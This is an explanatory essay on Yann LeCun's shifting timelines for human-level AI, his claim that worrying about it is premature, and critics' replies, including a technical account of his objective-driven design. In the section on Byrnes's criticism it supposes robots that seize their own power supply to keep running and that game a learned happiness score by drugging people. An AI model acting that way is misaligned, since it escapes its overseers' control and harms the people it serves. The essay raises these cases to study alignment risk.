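# Yann LeCun's timeline for human-level AI and his claim that it is too early to worry

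## 2017 to 2023: human-level AI is decades away and worry can wait

Yann LeCun is a French computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep neural networks, the technique behind modern AI. In *Testimony of Yann LeCun*, LeCun (2023) told a US Senate committee that he had developed the convolutional network, an image recognition method, at AT&T Bell Labs, become a professor at New York University in 2003, and joined Facebook (now Meta) in 2013 to create its AI research laboratory. He was Meta's chief AI scientist from 2018 until he left the company.

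When Hinton and Bengio began to warn in 2023 that AI might one day threaten humanity, LeCun did not join them. He had long held that human-level AI was decades away and that worrying about it was premature. In 2024 and 2025 he shortened his estimate to about a decade but stayed as calm as before, and critics asked whether his reason for waiting still held. That depends on how much of his earlier calm came from expecting a long timeline.

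Human-level AI means AI that matches people across the range of things they can learn and do. Most other speakers call roughly the same thing artificial general intelligence, or AGI. LeCun dislikes that term because he thinks human intelligence is specialized and only seems general to us. "There is no such thing as AGI", he argued in April 2024, in a report by The Next Web that the news site OODA Loop excerpted. Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. A large language model (LLM) learns to predict text, and today's chatbots and agents run on LLMs. A world model, which LeCun thinks LLMs lack, predicts how an action will change a situation.

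### The case against language models

LeCun bases his estimates on a technical judgement that LLMs, however large, will not reach human level. During training, an LLM fills in blanks in an enormous body of text and so forms an internal representation of meaning, style and syntax. In use, it predicts the next word, adds that word to its input, and predicts the one after. LeCun told the senators that this method's success had surprised people in the field, including him, but he still thought it was the wrong approach to human-level AI.

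His objection starts with the data. In a spring 2023 conversation with the AI researcher Andrew Ng, published as *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, he put the training text of current models at about a trillion words, which would take a person some 22,000 years to read at eight hours a day. (This assumes roughly 260 words a minute, an ordinary reading speed.) A teenager, by contrast, learns to drive in about 20 hours, and no machine could teach itself to drive in anything like that time. LeCun reasoned that the text must lack the knowledge a teenager picks up in a few weeks, since hundreds of lifetimes of reading do not supply it. In June 2023 he told CNBC, in remarks that Citi Newsroom carried, that most human knowledge "has nothing to do with language". An AI system could pass the bar exam but could not load a dishwasher, which a ten-year-old learns in ten minutes. Researchers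 call this pattern Moravec's paradox. Chess and essay writing, which look hard to people, are relatively simple for machines, while clearing the dinner table is not.

LeCun argues that text leaves out how the physical world behaves. In his view, planning means imagining several actions, predicting the result of each and choosing the best, so a system that cannot predict results cannot plan, however well it writes. He still held this view in January 2026, when he said he could not imagine building AI agents without the ability to predict the consequences of their own actions (Fortune, 2026). He also thinks LLMs are short of lasting memory and weak at reasoning. He compares them with cats because a cat has a mental model of the physical world, persistent memory and some capacity to reason (Simple Model, *AI Boom's Best-Credentialed Skeptic*, citing a Wall Street Journal profile).

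LeCun says LLMs impress people so much because humans mistake fluency for intelligence. He was still making this argument in April 2026, when he told an audience that such systems "fool us into thinking they are smart", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026).

Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) set out his alternative, a modular system that would learn how the world works, as humans and animals seem to. An early piece of it, an image model called I-JEPA, followed in June 2023. In training, the software hides large blocks of a picture, and I-JEPA predicts an abstract description of what they contain, whereas a generative model would try to fill in every missing pixel. Kahn (2023), in *Meta’s chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers ‘preposterous’*, reported that I-JEPA outscored many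 earlier methods on a range of vision tasks while using less computing power. This was a good result in image recognition, but I-JEPA was still far from a machine that can plan.

LeCun's critique also led him to make a forecast that has fared badly so far. At the Paris event where Kahn heard him, he predicted that developers would almost completely abandon LLMs within a few years. A week later, in an interview with The Hub, a Canadian publication, he bet that the current type would disappear "within five years". That bet runs to mid-2028, but in January 2026 he was complaining to Fortune that the industry was "completely LLM-pilled". The persistence of LLMs suggests that LeCun underestimated how far developers could take them, which is relevant when weighing his other forecasts from those years, though it does not prove that LLMs can reach human level.

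### The estimates

The earliest dated statement here is from April 2017, when LeCun spoke at an NYU programme for startups. *Facebook AI Chief Yann LeCun Says Machines Are Decades Away* (Castellanos, 2017) covered the talk for The Wall Street Journal and gave his view as "decades away". OODA Loop quotes him adding that nobody needed to worry about "some secretive company coming up with a solution in five years". He was right on that narrower point, since no company had human-level AI five years later.

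He returned to the question in 2023 under more pressure. In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time, and Bengio signed. LeCun and Ng held their conversation to oppose the pause. LeCun said there was "no question" that machines would equal or surpass people in every domain where people are intelligent, and he expected this in "the next few decades". Ng talked of 30 or 50 years. In June LeCun gave the BBC an estimate that Mogg, in *AI ‘godfather’ says fears of existential threat are overblown*, paraphrased as "years if not decades". Because the wording is the reporter's, the word "years" is weak evidence of LeCun's view.

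Bengio placed LeCun somewhat closer to the worried camp. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), he told senators in July that recent advances had led all three laureates to revise their estimates. On his website, he wrote that the three now believed human-level competence could come "within a few years or a couple of decades", rather than the decades or even centuries people had once expected. The physicist Max Tegmark, who debated LeCun that June, also had the impression that LeCun had shortened his timelines "a bit", though he told The Hub that LeCun should speak for himself. LeCun himself still said decades. Both accounts could be true, since "decades" is vague enough that he could have meant fewer of them in 2023 than in 2017.

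At the Senate hearing in September, LeCun did not estimate how many years human-level AI would take. Senator John Cornyn asked why AI, a field with roots in the 1950s, had suddenly become something everyone was talking about. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Advancing Intelligence in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), LeCun replied that researchers had repeatedly had a new idea, expected it to lead to machines as intelligent as humans, and found that it solved some problems but not that one. He expected LLMs to follow the same pattern. This history is a fair reason to distrust excitement about a new idea, but it doesn't show that the latest one will fail, because the idea that finally works will also have come after those failures.

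A month later, in a Financial Times interview ahead of the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, LeCun replaced the date with a condition. He said the debate on existential risk was "very premature" until researchers had at least a design for a machine that could learn as well as a cat. This house-cat threshold concerns learning, so a program does not meet it by knowing a great deal or writing well. A design would be enough, even if nobody had built the machine. In 2024, when a departing OpenAI researcher called for urgent work on controlling superhuman systems, LeCun repeated the idea more loosely on X, saying the field first needed "the beginning of a hint of a design" for something smarter than a house cat.

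The threshold makes some sense as a trigger for debate, because LeCun expects AI at the level of a cat or a dog to arrive years before human-level AI. He said so in December 2023, in a CNBC report that Newsio (2023) republished. Society would have those years to argue about the danger. LeCun did not say how many years there would be, and he proposed no test for deciding whether a design had reached the level of a cat.

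Tegmark had already raised a harder problem in reply to a remark, attributed to LeCun, that current AI had the equivalent of a rat's brain. He pointed out that GPT-4 could translate English into Chinese or turn a lullaby into a sonnet, which rats cannot do. Machine abilities do not progress from one animal's level to the next. A system could keep failing the cat's test while outperforming people at programming or persuasion, the skills that worry Tegmark.

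The CNBC report came from an event for the tenth anniversary of Meta's AI laboratory. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had recently predicted that AI would be "fairly competitive" with humans in under five years. LeCun disagreed, and remarked that people who believe AGI is near buy more of Huang's chips. DailyAI's *Meta’s AI chief Yann LeCun argues that AGI is far from imminent* (2023) quotes a later LinkedIn post in which he clarified that by "not any time soon" he meant "clearly not in the next 5 years". This rules out human-level AI before December 2028 but is compatible with its arrival in 2033. His later estimate of about a decade therefore departs from the "decades" of 2017 but is consistent with the LinkedIn post.

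### Four claims inside "too early"

LeCun tended to present "premature" as a single idea, but it combines at least four claims, and a person can accept some and reject the rest.

One claim is that human-level AI is far off, so worrying now is wasted or even harmful because it draws attention from nearer problems. This reasoning depends on dates, as Ng showed when he asked what a six-month pause could achieve on a 50-year journey. Six months is 1% of 50 years, but 5% of ten years and 10% of five. Any cut in the estimate therefore weakens this claim, which depends on the timeline more directly than any other part of LeCun's case.

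He also held that no design for human-level AI exists, so safety researchers have nothing definite to work on. He asked Ng how anyone could "design seatbelts for a car if the car doesn't exist", and he made the same point with jet engines and the house-cat threshold. This argument applies only until somebody produces a workable design, and until then a person who expects human-level AI within ten years can hold it as firmly as one who expects it in fifty. It depends more on his case against LLMs. If larger LLMs could reach human level, a design would already exist, and LeCun told The Hub that anyone who believed in that route should expect the resulting systems to be "intrinsically unsafe".

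LeCun never called present systems safe. In Paris he said that people who thought LLMs unsafe were right, and that LLMs were "also not the future". He conceded to Ng that current systems could be toxic or untruthful, and he favoured regulating products that reach the public. *Don’t Fear the Terminator*, his 2019 Scientific American article with the neuroscientist Tony Zador, listed other risks they took seriously, including AI weapons, economic disruption and failures in life-critical applications. But he denied that existing systems could escape human control, and told The Hub that it was hard enough to keep a top AI system running for an hour without a crash. This judgement does not depend on when human-level AI will arrive, but it covers only the machines of 2023 and has to be made again for each new generation.

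LeCun's last claim is that whoever builds human-level AI will be able to make it safe. He thought it very unlikely that people clever enough to create a superintelligent machine would be unable to give it good objectives. He expected no sudden leap, because engineers would start with systems much less intelligent than humans, run them in closed test environments with an off switch, and improve them gradually. Zador and LeCun argued that the machines would not seek power, because the urge to dominate comes from evolution among social animals and intelligence alone does not produce it; orangutans are clever but live largely solitary lives. LeCun also thought people could stop if all this failed. "If you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it", he said in Paris (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). He cited the nuclear-powered cars of the 1950s, a promising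 idea that engineers abandoned as too dangerous.

If this claim is true, it applies equally to a machine built in five years and one built in fifty, provided the builders do the safety work as they go. The evidence for it was thin in 2023. LeCun told The Hub that he had thought a lot about how to design AI for safety and had a potential solution, but added that "we don't know if it works" because nobody had built it. A few sentences later he said, "I have a solution. So I'm not worried."

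LeCun most clearly indicated why he was calm when The Hub asked him about Hinton. He said Hinton had once thought human-level AI was 50 or 100 years away, had recently lowered his estimate to perhaps 20, and had only then begun to think about the consequences. LeCun said he had been thinking about them for a long time, and that he and Hinton disagreed about whether an intelligent machine would want to dominate.

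## 2024 and 2025: the estimate falls to about a decade and critics use it against him

In 2024 LeCun began to estimate that human-level AI was about a decade away, where earlier he had said several decades. He usually attached a condition to the estimate, which people sometimes left out when they repeated it.

### Estimates and their conditions

LeCun gave the most cautious of the new estimates in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, from March 2024. He said that building machines with the abilities he finds missing in LLMs would take "at least a decade and probably much more", because researchers would run into problems nobody could foresee yet.

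By October he sounded less cautious, saying in a talk at the Hudson Forum that it would take years to get everything to work, "if not a decade". TechCrunch's *Meta’s AI chief says world models are key to ‘human-level AI’* (2024), which reports the talk, also has him saying that human-level AI could be "years to decades" away. An undated quotation from his time at Meta, in *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?*, may explain both estimates. In it he expects several years or perhaps a decade, but adds that "the distribution has a long tail", meaning it could take much longer.

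On a podcast in November he said human-level AI would "quite possibly" arrive within a decade. He estimated five to ten years if every plan succeeded and no unexpected obstacle appeared, which he thought was "almost certainly not going to happen". In December he spoke on a panel at Johns Hopkins University and, according to The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief LeCun says next-gen AI needs emotions to set goals*, told the audience that AGI was still several years away, but not decades or centuries. This is his shortest estimate and also the least reliable, because it is the reporter's paraphrase and includes no condition.

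In January 2025 LeCun made two forecasts that are easy to mistake for estimates of human-level AI. At the CES technology show, he expected AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, to become ubiquitous, but not for 10 to 15 years, according to ETCentric's *CES* (2025). Such programs can do this without matching people at everything. Agents built on LLMs were already doing long software tasks by 2026, so this forecast looks too slow unless he meant agents that plan with a world model. At Davos later that month, he predicted a new paradigm for AI architectures within "three to five years", according to the session transcript, World Economic Forum's *Debating Technology*. He thought that such systems might be able to plan, and that the coming decade might be the decade of robotics. On this view, researchers would have the right kind of machine in three to five years but would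 still have to bring it up to human level.

LeCun gave his fullest statement at the AI for Good summit in July 2025, where he said that machines might match or surpass people in nearly all domains "possibly within the next decade". The shortest time he could imagine was five years, and that was only for being "on a good path" to human-level intelligence. He said it could take ten years and would probably take more, because the work is almost always harder than researchers expect. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025) prints these remarks in full below a summary that gives his view as 5 to 10 years and omits the "probably more".

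Most of these statements fit a single forecast, in which human-level AI has almost no chance of arriving within five years, a real chance within ten, and some chance of taking much longer. The five-year minimum had hardly moved since his LinkedIn post of December 2023, but his view of the ten-year mark had changed. In March 2024 it was the earliest date he would consider, and by November he called arrival before then quite possible. He never gave a probability for it, so "about a decade" may not be his median estimate.

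His technical reasons stayed much the same, but his comparison of a child's data with an LLM's changed. In the Fridman interview he put an LLM's training text at about 20 trillion bytes, which would take a person 170,000 years to read. He then estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and receives about 20 million bytes a second through the optic nerve. That makes roughly a quadrillion bytes, some 50 times the LLM's total, and he concluded that most knowledge comes through the senses. Fridman objected that language is already compressed, so a byte of text may carry as much information as many bytes of vision. By the Johns Hopkins panel, The Decoder reported, LeCun was saying that the child had taken in about as much data as the largest LLMs. He still drew the same conclusion.

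### The Security Council speech

In a briefing to the UN Security Council on 19 December 2024, LeCun said that AI would at some point match and surpass human intellectual capabilities, but that this would not happen tomorrow. The UN has published two versions of the next part of his statement.

In the official record, UN Security Council's *9821st meeting* (2024), a new sentence begins "Probably over the next decade or two" and continues that superintelligent systems will do our bidding and remain under our control. Read literally, this is a strange forecast of how long control will last, because it leaves open who will be in charge after 20 years. The UN's automatic, unofficial transcript has a full stop after "two". The phrase then refers to when the machines will arrive (not tomorrow, probably over the next decade or two), and the promise of control is a separate sentence with no time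 limit.

An official record would normally settle the matter, especially since the transcription software was poor enough to turn LeCun's name into "Jan Laakmann". But the unofficial punctuation makes better sense of the speech, because LeCun then follows "not tomorrow" with an estimate of when, and that estimate agrees with what he was saying elsewhere. He probably meant that human-level AI would arrive in 10 to 20 years. Anyone who quotes the speech as a dated estimate should still mention that the official text attaches the date to something else.

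LeCun expressed no new alarm when he gave these estimates. In January 2024 he defended to TIME his description of existential risk from AI as "preposterous", although he allowed that, for misuse, future systems were "a different story" from current ones. On a slide for a talk at Harvard that March, LeCun (2024) wrote that people should welcome, and "not fear", machines that surpass human intelligence. In October he told an audience at Columbia University that the main risk was control of AI by a handful of companies, as Currin reported in *Meta’s Yann LeCun Asks How AIs will Match — and Exceed — Human-level Intelligence* (2024). He also assured the Security Council that there was no evidence that current forms of AI posed an existential risk, or even a much greater threat than search engines and textbooks. That assurance covered only current systems, and in the same speech he said that the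 machines of the next decade or two would be very different.

### The case for starting now

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued in April 2025 that what now passes for a long timeline to advanced AI is about as long as the old short one. Before ChatGPT, she recalled, people with "short timelines" thought that very advanced AI might come within 10 or 20 years. They wanted to start immediately on safety research, international agreement and security at AI companies, because these could take years or decades. People with "long timelines" saw no evidence that such AI would come in the next 30 years or so and thought preparation a waste of time. Toner (2025), in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*, called this a perfectly sensible disagreement. In her subtitle, she wrote that the prospect of human-level AI in the 2030s "should be jarring".

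LeCun does not fit exactly into either of the two old camps Toner described. In 2017 he shared the long-timeline camp's date and its conclusion. By 2025 he had roughly the short-timeline camp's date but still held the long-timeline camp's conclusion. Toner mentioned a 2016 essay that took 8,500 words to defend a chance of more than 10% that advanced AI would exist by 2036. Nine years later LeCun, a sceptic, treated almost the same date as a real possibility in a passing remark. His change of date is awkward for him to the extent that his lack of worry depended on the date. Only one of his four earlier claims depended on it directly, so Toner's argument weakens that claim, and the other three have to be judged separately.

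The argument also assumes that preparation is slow. Besides the horizon, which is how long a speaker expects it to be until human-level AI exists, LeCun's critics need two other quantities. Lead time is how long safety research, standards and institutions take to become ready. Warning time is the time between an agreed sign that human-level AI is near and its arrival.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had made lead time central to his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He argued that if astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would call it too soon to worry. People would start work at once because they could not know in advance how long a solution would take.

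Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, applied similar reasoning to LeCun's own research programme in an online exchange in 2025. Byrnes agrees with LeCun that LLMs will not scale up to human-level AI, so his criticism does not depend on their doing so. He considered the rule that preparation should start when the time left until human-level AI has shrunk to the time needed to prepare. He thought the rule useless because we will not know either number until it is too late, and because there is plenty of work to do in the meantime.

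Byrnes then asked when the clock should start for LeCun's approach. LeCun had published his proposal in 2022, and few people had felt any urgency about it. If people begin to feel urgency only once such a system impresses them, for instance by using language and solving problems that defeat current LLMs, Byrnes guessed that human-level AI would then be zero to two years away. He argued that a line of research can spend a decade or more in obscure papers and still move quickly once it starts to work. The house-cat threshold has the same problem. LeCun set it more than a year after publishing his design, so he evidently did not think the design met it.

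The writer Byrnes was answering had argued that AGI by 2032 was extremely unlikely. The writer replied that when AI will arrive and when to prepare for it are separate questions, since someone could coherently call for preparation now even if AGI were 50 or 100 years away. This defends the forecast but concedes that a long horizon is not by itself a reason to wait. Byrnes had pointed to the seven years of LLM progress from 2018 to 2025. For comparison, the writer offered some historical intervals, including the 41 years from backpropagation (1970), the method by which neural networks learn from their errors, to AlexNet (which the writer dated to 2011), the image recognition program that made deep learning famous. These intervals give some indication of how long an idea takes to mature, but they don't measure warning time, which begins when the results are already impressive.

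LeCun expects more warning than Byrnes does, because he thinks animal-level AI will come first. In July 2025 he said "we're going to have some time" to make the systems safe, but again gave no number of years. Byrnes gave a figure, but only as a guess.

As an illustration, if safety work takes eight years and the agreed sign comes three years before human-level AI, people who wait for the sign will finish five years late. If human-level AI is ten years away, they start in year 7 and finish in year 15. If it is 40 years away, they start in year 37 and finish in year 45. The delay is the same because it equals the time the work takes minus the warning time. With Byrnes's warning time, it would be six to eight years. People who start today finish with two years to spare in the first case and 32 in the second, so a longer timeline helps only those who start before the sign. But if the warning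 time is at least as long as the work takes, waiting does no harm and LeCun is right to be relaxed about it.

There is little evidence on how long the lead time is. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) recalls that ten years earlier he did not know what a colleague meant by "AI governance", a field the colleague was trying to found. The field now has hundreds of practitioners. One field's history is not enough to establish the lead time, but it suggests that building expertise takes years rather than months.

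Ord is mainly concerned with how to plan when nobody knows the date. His own median for AI that transforms the world is 2038, and he gives an 80% chance that it comes between three and 100 years from now. He warns policymakers against two mistakes. One is to pick whichever credible date suits them, like a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. The other is to wait for the uncertainty to clear up, which probably won't happen until the events have begun and only the bluntest responses are left. LeCun's forecast allows for early dates and has a long tail, much like the forecasts Ord recommends. Ord would have him plan for the whole range, including the possibility that progress is faster than he expects.

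### Whether early work would carry over

Russell's asteroid differs from AI in a way that favours LeCun. Astronomers know what an asteroid is and can calculate its path, so engineers can work on deflecting it decades ahead. Nobody in 2024 could describe a human-level AI that precisely. If its design turns out to be unlike anything that exists now, much of the earlier safety work may be wasted. LeCun made this point with his seatbelt comparison.

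The writer who answered Byrnes made this objection in more detail. In one imagined scenario, AGI combines deep learning with hand-written logic and becomes powerful very suddenly. In another, engineers copy a mouse's brain in software around 2065 and a human's around 2125, and the copies improve slowly over the following decades. The writer doubted that any single course of action would make sense in both, or that its supporters could show it would not make things worse.

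A simple inequality puts these considerations together. Starting early is worth it if

p × f × L > c

where p is the chance that waiting turns out to be too late, f is the share of early work that carries over to the machines people eventually build, L is the loss that this work would avoid, and c is its cost. (L is an expected loss, so it is smaller for anyone who thinks that unprepared builders would probably manage anyway. It also treats useful work as reducing the loss in proportion, which is a simplification.)

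Suppose again that L is 100 times c. Early work is then worth doing if p × f is above 1%. Someone who expects very little warning might put p at 40% but think only 2% of today's work will carry over. The product is 0.8%, so this person should wait. Someone else who expects ample warning might put p at only 5% but think half the work will carry over. The product is 2.5%, so this person should start now, despite being much less worried about running out of time.

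LeCun proposed to wait for a sign, so p depends on the lead time and the warning time, as in the example above. His shorter estimate therefore affects p less than it would if he planned to wait a fixed number of years. In that case, bringing human-level AI forward from several decades to one would make lateness much more likely. The new estimate may affect f more. Ord points out that the core technology can change completely over nine years; LLMs did not exist nine years before he wrote. A reader who replied to the forum version of his essay, *Broad timelines*, concluded that it is easier to aim work at a near date because less will have changed by then. Today's safety work is more likely to be relevant if human-level AI might come in ten years than if it will take fifty.

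LeCun can answer that the number of years left is the wrong guide to f, because he expects the architecture to change within a few years anyway. If he is right, methods for making LLMs behave may be of little use for human-level AI. But f varies a lot with the kind of work. Some of the preparations Toner lists, such as protecting AI companies from theft and agreeing on which systems are too dangerous to build, depend much less on the architecture than research into LLMs does. Ord similarly favours founding research fields and training people, who can change subject when the technology changes.

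Early precautions also differ in their downsides. LeCun thinks restricting the release of models would do great harm. He told Fridman that keeping AI under lock and key for security would lead to "a very bad future" in which a few companies control what everyone reads. Having a few more researchers study how to control future systems would have almost no downside by comparison. LeCun also has particular reason to expect safety research on his own design to remain useful. The design has been public since 2022, and Byrnes has already written a critique of its safety. If engineers end up building it, most of the critique will still apply.

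## LeCun's answer: safety is engineered as the machines are built

LeCun accepts that human-level AI will need safety work, but he disagrees with his critics about when people can usefully do it and who should do it. On the Lex Fridman Podcast he said that engineers would learn how to add guardrails as they built up from animal-level machines. A guardrail is a built-in objective or constraint that every plan a machine makes must satisfy. He doesn't expect a mathematical proof that the result is safe. He expects that some guardrails will be wrong, and that when a machine does something unexpected, its builders will correct it.

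He also told Fridman that AI needs no "specific provisions" for safety, because a better system will be more controllable and therefore safer. On this view, safety research is largely guesswork until a design exists, and ordinary engineering after that. Whether he is right depends a good deal on the kind of machine he has in mind.

### How the 2022 design chooses an action

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022), a position paper, describes the design LeCun now calls objective-driven AI. He credited almost all of its ideas to earlier work and expected that getting the design to work would probably take many years.

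The machine would choose its actions in a loop. A perception module turns signals from the sensors into an estimate of the present state of the world, s(0). An actor module, which does the planning, proposes a sequence of actions, a(0), a(1) and so on. The world model then predicts the state that each action would lead to:

s(t+1) = Pred(s(t), a(t))

Each prediction becomes the starting point for the next, so the machine can simulate a whole course of action before it moves. A cost module gives every predicted state a number, higher for worse states, and adds the numbers up. The actor keeps adjusting the actions until it settles on a sequence with a low total. The machine carries out only the first action or first few, then observes the world again and makes a new plan. Control engineers have long planned this way with models they wrote by hand, but LeCun's machine would learn its world model,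 and part of its cost module, from experience.

The cost of a state has two parts:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC is the intrinsic cost, which the designers write and the machine cannot change by learning. It measures immediate discomfort, such as damage or a low battery, and Meta AI also listed violations of hard-coded behavioural constraints. TC is the critic, a trained module that estimates what the intrinsic cost will be later. It learns by taking a past state from memory and comparing its estimate for that state with the intrinsic cost that followed. This lets the machine account for discomfort further ahead than it can practically simulate. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023), a set of lecture notes on the design, treats changes in the critic as the way culture, norms and other people influence the machine, which means the machine would learn much of what we would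 call its manners.

LeCun wanted the intrinsic cost fixed so that the machine could not drift towards bad behaviour. But each term in it has a weight, which another module, the configurator, adjusts to suit the task. A term that serves as a safety guardrail could therefore lose most of its weight even if nobody can delete it. LeCun warned that complicated adjustments could make the basic drives, including any guardrail terms, hard to control. He also called the configurator the "most mysterious" part of the proposal and left open how it would learn to divide a task into subgoals.

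Planning is slow, so the design also has a faster mode for familiar tasks. In this mode, a trained network goes straight from the perceived state to an action, without using the world model or the cost. The network learns by copying actions that the planner chose earlier.

### Guardrails instead of fine-tuning

LeCun thinks this design could be safe in a way that LLMs cannot. In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, a 2023 interview, he said that a system with hard-wired objectives could not, "by construction", produce an output that broke its guardrails. In a February 2025 talk in Paris, partly transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called for systems that are "controllable and safe by design", whereas LLMs depend on fine-tuning.

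Fine-tuning is further training on examples of good answers or on people's ratings of a model's answers. It makes bad answers less likely, but the tuned model still does not search for the answer that best meets an explicit objective. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun says developers can tune a model for common questions, but there are endless unusual ones, on which a system that seemed brilliant can suddenly look stupid. His example is about wrong answers, but the same reasoning applies to harmful ones. An objective-driven machine would instead compare possible plans against its objectives each time it planned.

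This is an advantage, though a smaller one than "by construction" suggests. The fast mode skips the comparison and relies on training, much as an LLM does. Even when the machine plans, it can apply its guardrails only to the results it predicts.

On the Lex Fridman Podcast, LeCun suggested one guardrail that tells the machine to obey humans and another that tells it not to obey if this would hurt other humans. In August 2025, after Hinton proposed giving AI something like a maternal instinct, LeCun replied on LinkedIn that this was a simplified version of his own approach, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts to protect humanity*. He named subservience to humans and empathy as guardrails, and added many simple rules, such as not running people over and not swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife. He thought these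 would do for machines what instincts do for animals.

The kitchen-knife rule is the easiest of these to build. A robot's cameras can detect a person nearby and a knife in its hand, so the robot can follow the rule without predicting what will happen next. No sensor detects obedience or empathy, so designers would have to define them in terms of things a machine can measure or train a network to recognize them. A trained network can be wrong in unfamiliar situations, which is LeCun's complaint about fine-tuning.

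LeCun told TIME that designing guardrails was easier than people suggested because it resembled writing laws for humans. People find loopholes in laws and legislators then amend them, so the comparison fits his idea of gradual correction. It gives less support to the stronger claim that a machine would be unable to misbehave.

### When the world model is wrong

A simple example, with invented numbers, shows why so much depends on prediction. A delivery robot can cross a busy hall directly or go round it. The direct path costs 2 for time and energy, plus 100 times the predicted chance p of hitting someone. The detour costs 5 and carries no risk. The robot takes the direct path when

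2 + 100p < 5

which means when p is below 3%. Suppose the true chance is 10%. A robot that predicted this correctly would put the cost of the direct path at 12 and go round. If its world model predicts only 2%, it puts the cost at 4 and crosses the hall. The designers gave it the right objective, and it followed that objective exactly.

Replacing the penalty with a hard limit does not help here. If the designers forbid any path with a predicted chance above 3%, the robot still crosses because it predicts only 2%. A hard limit instead protects against the robot deciding that a risk is worth taking. If the detour had a cost of 30, the penalty alone would let the robot accept any risk below 28%, while the limit would still stop it at 3%. A hard limit would also protect against a configurator that cut the penalty's weight from 100 to 10. With that weight, even a robot that correctly predicted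 10% would calculate a cost of 3 for the direct path and take it.

The designers could set the limit lower to allow for mistakes. If the world model never underestimates a danger by more than a factor of five, a limit of 0.6% on the predicted chance keeps the true chance below 3%. But the robot would then make many unnecessary detours, and the designers would still need to know how wrong the model can be in places where nobody has tested it.

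LeCun has suggested a better remedy, though he was discussing science at the time. He told Manyika that future systems should be able to predict how reliable their own predictions are. A robot that rated its 2% estimate as little better than a guess could slow down or ask for help. But LeCun added that when a system is unsure what an action will do, it should take the action, observe the result and correct its model. He compared this to babies throwing toys from a high chair to see whether they fall. A robot that experimented this way in a crowded hall could injure someone, so a safe machine would also need a rule about which experiments to avoid.

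### Byrnes's criticism

*LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2023) raised a more basic difficulty, since the robot in the hall at least had the right objective. Byrnes thought LeCun's architecture might lead to a controllable, kind AI if somebody worked out what to put in the intrinsic cost. But LeCun had described that cost in only a few phrases, and Byrnes argued that following them would probably produce a machine that did not care about people and tried to escape their control.

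Some of the drives LeCun listed, including hunger, pain and curiosity, would cause trouble by themselves. A robot that wants to keep its battery charged, and works out that people might decide not to charge it, has a reason to secure its own power supply. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, meaning that control, resources and survival are useful for almost any goal. This directly challenges LeCun's argument from orangutans, since the robot has no urge to dominate anyone and seeks control only to stay charged. Byrnes thinks leaving out the three drives would not solve the problem, because a machine may need curiosity to learn, and even a useful goal such as designing a better solar cell creates similar incentives.

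In his paper, LeCun also proposed social drives, such as pleasure at the joy of nearby humans and discomfort at their pain. He did not explain how to build them, so Byrnes guessed at a method. People watch video from the robot's cameras and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether the humans nearby are happy or are praising the robot. Engineers train a network to predict the ratings, freeze it and place it in the intrinsic cost. Byrnes then imagined a robot that straps people into beds and keeps them on heroin drips. The people are joyful, keep the robot company and thank it constantly, so the network gives excellent scores. Byrnes did not predict this exact outcome, but he thought some failure of this kind was likely.

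The trouble comes from generalization, or how a trained system handles cases unlike its training examples. The frozen network has to score situations that its raters never saw. Similarly, the critic learned from the costs of past situations but must estimate the cost of plans nobody has tried. Byrnes called both problems adversarial because the machine searches for whatever scores best, so it will tend to find the places where the scoring is wrong.

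Suppose the robot in the hall considers 100 direct routes, each with a true 10% chance of hitting someone. Its world model usually predicts this risk correctly, but each route has an independent 1-in-50 chance of being wrongly rated at 2%. If the robot considered only one route, it would be misled 2% of the time. With 100 routes, the chance that at least one is misjudged is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. The robot will choose a misjudged route whenever there is one, because its predicted cost of 4 is lower than that of the detour or any correctly judged route. Searching more routes therefore makes the robot more likely to take one with a 10% chance of hitting someone.

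One reader objected in the comments that the intrinsic cost would take the machine's internal description of the world as input, not raw video. Byrnes replied that this might reduce the first generalization problem but would make the rating harder, because people would have to judge internal states they could not read. The machine would also keep revising those descriptions as it learned, while the module that scored them stayed the same. Another reader suggested letting the world model change slowly enough for people and safety checks to keep up. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023) proposed changes to the architecture in response to Byrnes. LeCun does not appear to have replied.

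Byrnes admitted that he had to invent the details he criticized, and LeCun might produce a better intrinsic cost. They also agree on more than their tone suggests. LeCun told TIME that making AI safe was a complicated engineering problem that "we haven't even begun to solve" because there was no good design. Byrnes answers that the paper already has enough detail for work on the intrinsic cost to begin. He wants that work to come first, because otherwise people might finish, and even publish, a recipe for capable AI before anyone knew how to make it friendly. He compared building the rest of the machine in the meantime to breeding a new intelligent species without knowing whether it would care about humans. He conceded that humans are sometimes kind, which suggests that a solution exists, but thought this fell well short of proof.

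### The turbojet comparison

LeCun uses an analogy from aviation to defend engineering safety as the machines are built. He told the BBC in June 2023 that people worry about AI because they cannot imagine how anyone could make it safe, and compared this to asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. In remarks carried by 21st Century Chronicle, he said that turbojets did not yet exist then and that engineers later made them "incredibly reliable". In a statement that appears in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI safety* (2023), he used 1920 instead of 1930.

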